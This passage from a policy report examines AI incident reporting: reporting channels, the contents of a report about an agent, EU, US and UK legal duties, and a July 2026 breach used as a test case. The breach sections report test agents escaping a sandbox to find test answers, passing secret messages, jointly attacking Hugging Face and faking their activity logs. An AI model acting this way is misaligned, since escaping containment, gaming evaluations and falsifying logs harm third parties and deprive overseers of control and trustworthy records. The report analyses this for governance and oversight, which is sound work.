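| Users and their families | The harm itself, and often the whole conversation | Not knowing whom to tell, or not wanting to share private messages |
| Outside researchers | Weaknesses that have not yet harmed anyone | Legal uncertainty and little access to company records |

AI companies need a way to receive complaints and pass the serious ones to the government, because users can't be relied on to find the right government office themselves. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Since a company may prefer not to pass complaints on, the public should also be able to report directly to the government.

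Employees need a way to report that avoids their employer. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asks where a whistleblower at an AI laboratory would go, and proposes a voluntary national reporting hub in the United States. Anonymity helps, but it doesn't remove the fear of reprisals, and it makes it difficult to ask follow-up questions, as ASRS analysts do by phone. ASRS compromises by keeping the reporter's identity only until its analysts have finished their questions.

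CSET proposes combining three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, people and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy way to send in what they know. All three channels would use a standard set of basic information, which individual sectors could add to. An independent agency would investigate the most serious cases, as the AAIB does for aircraft. CSET argues that each channel has gaps when used alone, because a legal duty misses incidents its wording doesn't cover, and volunteers and journalists report only what they happen to notice.

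Wei and Heim go further into how to build such channels. They drew on nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Their framework amounts to seven decisions:

- whether the aim is to learn or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the system covers safety, security or people's rights
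- whether it accepts near misses and known weaknesses as well as actual harm
- whether the law requires reports
- who gets to know the reporter's name
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information or punishing someone

The first decision, what the reporting system is for, affects most of the others. To hold a company accountable, a regulator generally needs a legal duty to report, the company's name and the power to impose penalties. Getting pilots to admit their mistakes usually requires voluntary reporting, confidentiality and protection from punishment. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare for this reason, and suggest separate ones. Combining their suggestion with CSET's proposal would mean compulsory reports of severe harm to a regulator and voluntary reports of near misses to a body that can't punish anyone.

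Separate reporting systems can share a single contact point. The US Coast Guard runs one that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious boats, and passes each to the right agency. A similar contact point for AI would let people report a chatbot's mistake without first working out whether it was a matter of safety, privacy or medicine.

### What a report about an agent should contain

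The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. The public knew this within days, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists many things that outsiders still needed to know, including how well the sandbox was built. Escaping from a badly built sandbox is much less impressive than escaping from a good one, and calls for a different remedy.

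Their questions and the SAFE draft's list of evidence suggest that a useful report should include:

- the task, the instructions and any pressure on the agent to succeed at all costs
- the version of the model, its safeguards, and how these differed from those of the public version
- a record of each step, including the tools the agent used and the accounts and permissions it had
- when and how somebody noticed, how long it took to stop the agent, and whether any harm continues
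- earlier incidents of the same kind, and whom the company has warned

A company can't supply all of this on the first day. Under SAFE's draft, members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, file a first confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and explain the repairs within 90. Four business days is too slow for an emergency, which would need a faster route to the government. The draft would also require members to report an agent's break-in at a real company even if it happened because the agent thought it was in a simulation.

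### A wrong dose

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to update drug records from doctors' notes. A patient takes methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and the agent changes "weekly" to "daily". Daily doses can kill. A nurse finds the entry odd, checks with the doctor and corrects it before the patient takes an extra tablet.

The nurse knows that the record was wrong, but she may not know that an agent changed it, especially if the agent works through the doctor's account. The hospital's IT staff could find out from the logs. The company that sold the agent might be able to check whether it had made the same change elsewhere. The developer of the underlying model would probably see nothing unusual, and the patient would know nothing unless somebody told him.

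The nurse is therefore the person most likely to report, and the natural place to do so is the hospital's incident system, which in England feeds a national NHS database. She may not bother, because she is busy and nobody was hurt. If she does report but writes only "wrong frequency, corrected", the hospital will probably blame a careless doctor. The form should include a question about whether software wrote or changed the entry. If the answer is yes or "don't know", IT staff should save the logs before the system deletes them and send the relevant part, without the patient's name, to the seller. The hospital may also have to deal with the medicines regulator, depending on whether the agent counts as a medical device.

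The seller might discover that its latest update misreads a common abbreviation, and fix it for all its customers. But if the fault is in the underlying model, another seller's agent could make the same mistake in a different hospital, and neither seller would know about the other's case. A neutral body that received both reports could spot the connection, ask the model's developer to investigate and warn every hospital using the model, ideally before a busy nurse misses the mistake.

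## Reporting duties in the EU, the US and the UK

By the end of 2026 the EU and three American states had laws requiring AI companies to report certain incidents, while Britain mostly had plans. The EU has two duties, one for companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that marks exams or helps decide who gets a benefit, and one for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The American laws apply to frontier developers. The table leaves out Illinois, whose law closely resembles the other two.

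| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider, usually the seller | The developer | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Start date | August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Same as California |
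| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | A national regulator | The European AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state government |
| What follows | The provider investigates and the regulator can act | Regular updates and a final report | No compulsory investigation | Fines for breaking the law |
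| What is public | Nothing routinely | Nothing routinely | A yearly summary from 2027 | A yearly report |

### Two duties in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. The Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of these:

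- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is close to the OECD's definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism that many of the terms are vague. The definition leaves out near misses, so a provider would not have to report a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time.

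A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has told the regulator, it can't change the system in a way that might hide the cause. This is a sensible rule for software, because fixing the fault could otherwise erase the evidence.

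The reporting duty in Article 73 is due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, including the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 for most systems. The proposal leaves Article 73's start date unchanged, but the duty applies to almost no one until that part takes effect. A company that sells exam-marking software therefore probably has nothing to report yet.

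The European Commission published draft guidance with practical examples and a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but no final version seems to have been published.

For frontier AI, the more important duty is in Article 55, which already applies. It covers models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

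The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The report must cover the chain of events, the model's role in it and the root cause.

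Signatories must also watch the news, research papers and incident databases for cases involving their models, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. This partly addresses the problem that developers often can't see the harm their models do. The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies a little but doesn't remove the risk of lawsuits.

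Neither duty is likely to have required a report of the Belgian man's suicide, because companion chatbots aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the one he used ran on a fairly small model.

### American states and Congress

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure. The text that the California Legislature passed has four kinds of critical safety incident:

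- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. "Catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
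- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test meant to elicit it doesn't count.

In California, any frontier developer must report incidents within 15 days, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. For example, they must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also report incidents.

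The incident reports can contain very little detail. The section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. A developer could comply without revealing what instructions the model had, how long it ran or who noticed. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's emergency office must give legislators its first annual report on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

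Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way as California does. New York's law, which starts on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law starts on the same day and also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor might find an incident that the company had missed or decided not to report.

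Congress has not made AI incident reporting mandatory, though several bills have addressed it. The Secure AI Act of 2024 would have set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act passed the House science committee in September 2024. ITIF (2024), a technology think tank, supported it because nobody was tracking AI failures systematically. But the bill would only have required a report on establishing a database, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

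Newer bills would go further. Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the worst ones, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if it caused no harm.

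### Britain's plans

In February 2026 the British government was still resisting AI-specific reporting. When MPs proposed adding it to the network security bill, Kanishka Narayan replied that the bill didn't single out any risk factors for reporting (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*).

A summer of incidents seems to have changed his mind. On 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan announced amendments to the same bill to deal with loss of control and AI-powered threats. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", and a way to review serious incidents properly. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the government planned to make frontier companies submit safety reports and accept monitoring, and was ready to legislate.

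Ministers tabled an amendment to the bill on 19 October to help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, companies probably won't have to report AI incidents under it until ministers have written the detailed rules.

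The amendment could reach foreign developers. If an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer and require tests. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that ministers introduced these broad powers at the last stage for amendments, leaving almost no time for scrutiny. She has a good point about procedure, particularly as the definition of an incident may also come later.

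She also worries about access, citing research showing that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Regulation may explain some of the difference, but the UK had delays without a general AI law, so a duty to report incidents is unlikely to affect access much by itself.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want the government to go further, though it doesn't have to accept their conclusions. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting, the lack of powers to halt a deployment, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee praises the AI Security Institute, but points out that it isn't a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will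 disclose incidents.

The UK government has sent mixed signals since then. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that developers should "report incidents rapidly", as part of one of four principles he wants to take to the G20, according to a transcript published by the committee's chair (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models because he feared that Britain would lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). A reporting duty would demand much less of companies than compulsory testing, but a company that dislikes it may also threaten to withhold its technology from Britain.

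If the plans become law, they will meet much of what Shaffer Shane asked for in 2025, namely compulsory reports of serious security incidents and some power over developers. The plans also cover near misses, which is closer to his 2024 proposal. The October announcements don't include his easiest request, that the government report failures in its own use of AI, or anything for companion chatbots or wrongly marked exams. The central desk he wanted at DSIT would also have to be based elsewhere, since Narayan now works from the Cabinet Office and a merged business and science department.

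### The Hugging Face breach under each regime

The July 2026 breach is a useful test of these rules because it was clearly serious but injured nobody. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one of the models running the agents was unreleased.

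California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, of the state's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or enormous damage, so only the fourth, deception, could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, doubted that the breach met every part of that test. It wasn't clear that the agents had deceived OpenAI rather than used every available means to complete the task. The evaluation exception probably didn't apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability and hadn't meant to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach was far less serious than mass injury.

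The case that the agents were deceptive became stronger in August, when the research group METR reported that they had faked parts of their activity logs. On catastrophic risk, a lawyer could argue that the routes to catastrophe listed in the law include cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The state evidently wasn't persuaded. But Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is hard to answer. A company often can't tell whether its model was deceptive or has become more dangerous until somebody investigates, and under SB 53 it doesn't have to report until it knows.

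The same definition would probably give the same result in New York and Illinois, however short the deadline. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

OpenAI notified the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Article 73 doesn't apply, because OpenAI's test agents weren't a high-risk system on sale. The notification fits Article 55 and the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches much better. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had a duty to report, since a careful company might notify the authorities anyway. California's emergency office had no right to a report, even though California is OpenAI's home state.

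No AI-specific reporting duty applied in Britain. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Under Narayan's October plans, the breach could count as a serious incident, depending on how the detailed rules treat a test inside an American company.

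OpenAI largely determined what investigators could learn. It let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An air accident investigator would not accept such terms from an airline. The EU regime doesn't require an independent investigation either, or make developers share lessons with each other. California's attorney general has opened an inquiry, but he could have done so without SB 53.

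### GovAI's remedies and the objections to them

GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the breach shows why most of them would help:

1. **Report near misses.** An agent that escapes but is caught at the next barrier reveals much the same weakness as one that gets through.
2. **Include training, testing and internal use.** OpenAI's agents did their damage before the public could use one of the models.
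3. **Require independent investigations** of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that the company can't choose which days to examine.
4. **Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing that OpenAI was responsible.
5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** This matters more when agents can tamper with their own logs.
6. **Try out safe harbours,** which would protect companies from some consequences if they report early and candidly.
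7. **Make developers plan repairs,** check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has asked California to widen SB 53. It wants the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not an agent that deceived its developer and did not affect another company. GovAI's version should cover that case.

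Wider reporting duties would place a greater burden on companies. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks supports incident reporting but warns against heavy-handed regulation, according to Muncaster. Arnold and Llerena think the burden can stay small if companies have to report only the most severe incidents quickly and can include less urgent ones in periodic reports. They also warn against tying the duty to a company's own risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, since the company could then avoid having to report by assessing risks less carefully.

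Complaints about duplication are fair, since OpenAI might soon have to report the same breach to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and later to the UK and the US federal government, on different forms and with different deadlines. The three states' shared definition helps, and California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. The EU similarly limits Article 73 for medical devices and some other products that already have reporting rules. The Commission also wants its approach to align with the OECD's common reporting framework, which would make a single form more realistic.

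Secrecy is a harder problem, because companies have commercial rivals and a detailed account of a security flaw can help the next attacker. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality and suggest that companies could sometimes report in anonymous, aggregated form. But there are so few frontier developers that readers would recognise the company in an anonymous account of 700 agents attacking another company. Officials may therefore make the details too vague for anyone to learn from. A better compromise might be to give full reports to governments and other developers under strict confidentiality, and publish a shorter account once the flaw is fixed. The EU can already share confidential information with other countries if they sign an agreement, which could help Britain and the United States.

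None of these rules helps much if the developer doesn't notice the incident. The deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that notices one late could meet a 72-hour deadline and still report it months after it happened. Baker points out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal wasn't discovered for months. She wants any reporting duty to come with proper monitoring of what agents do while they are running.
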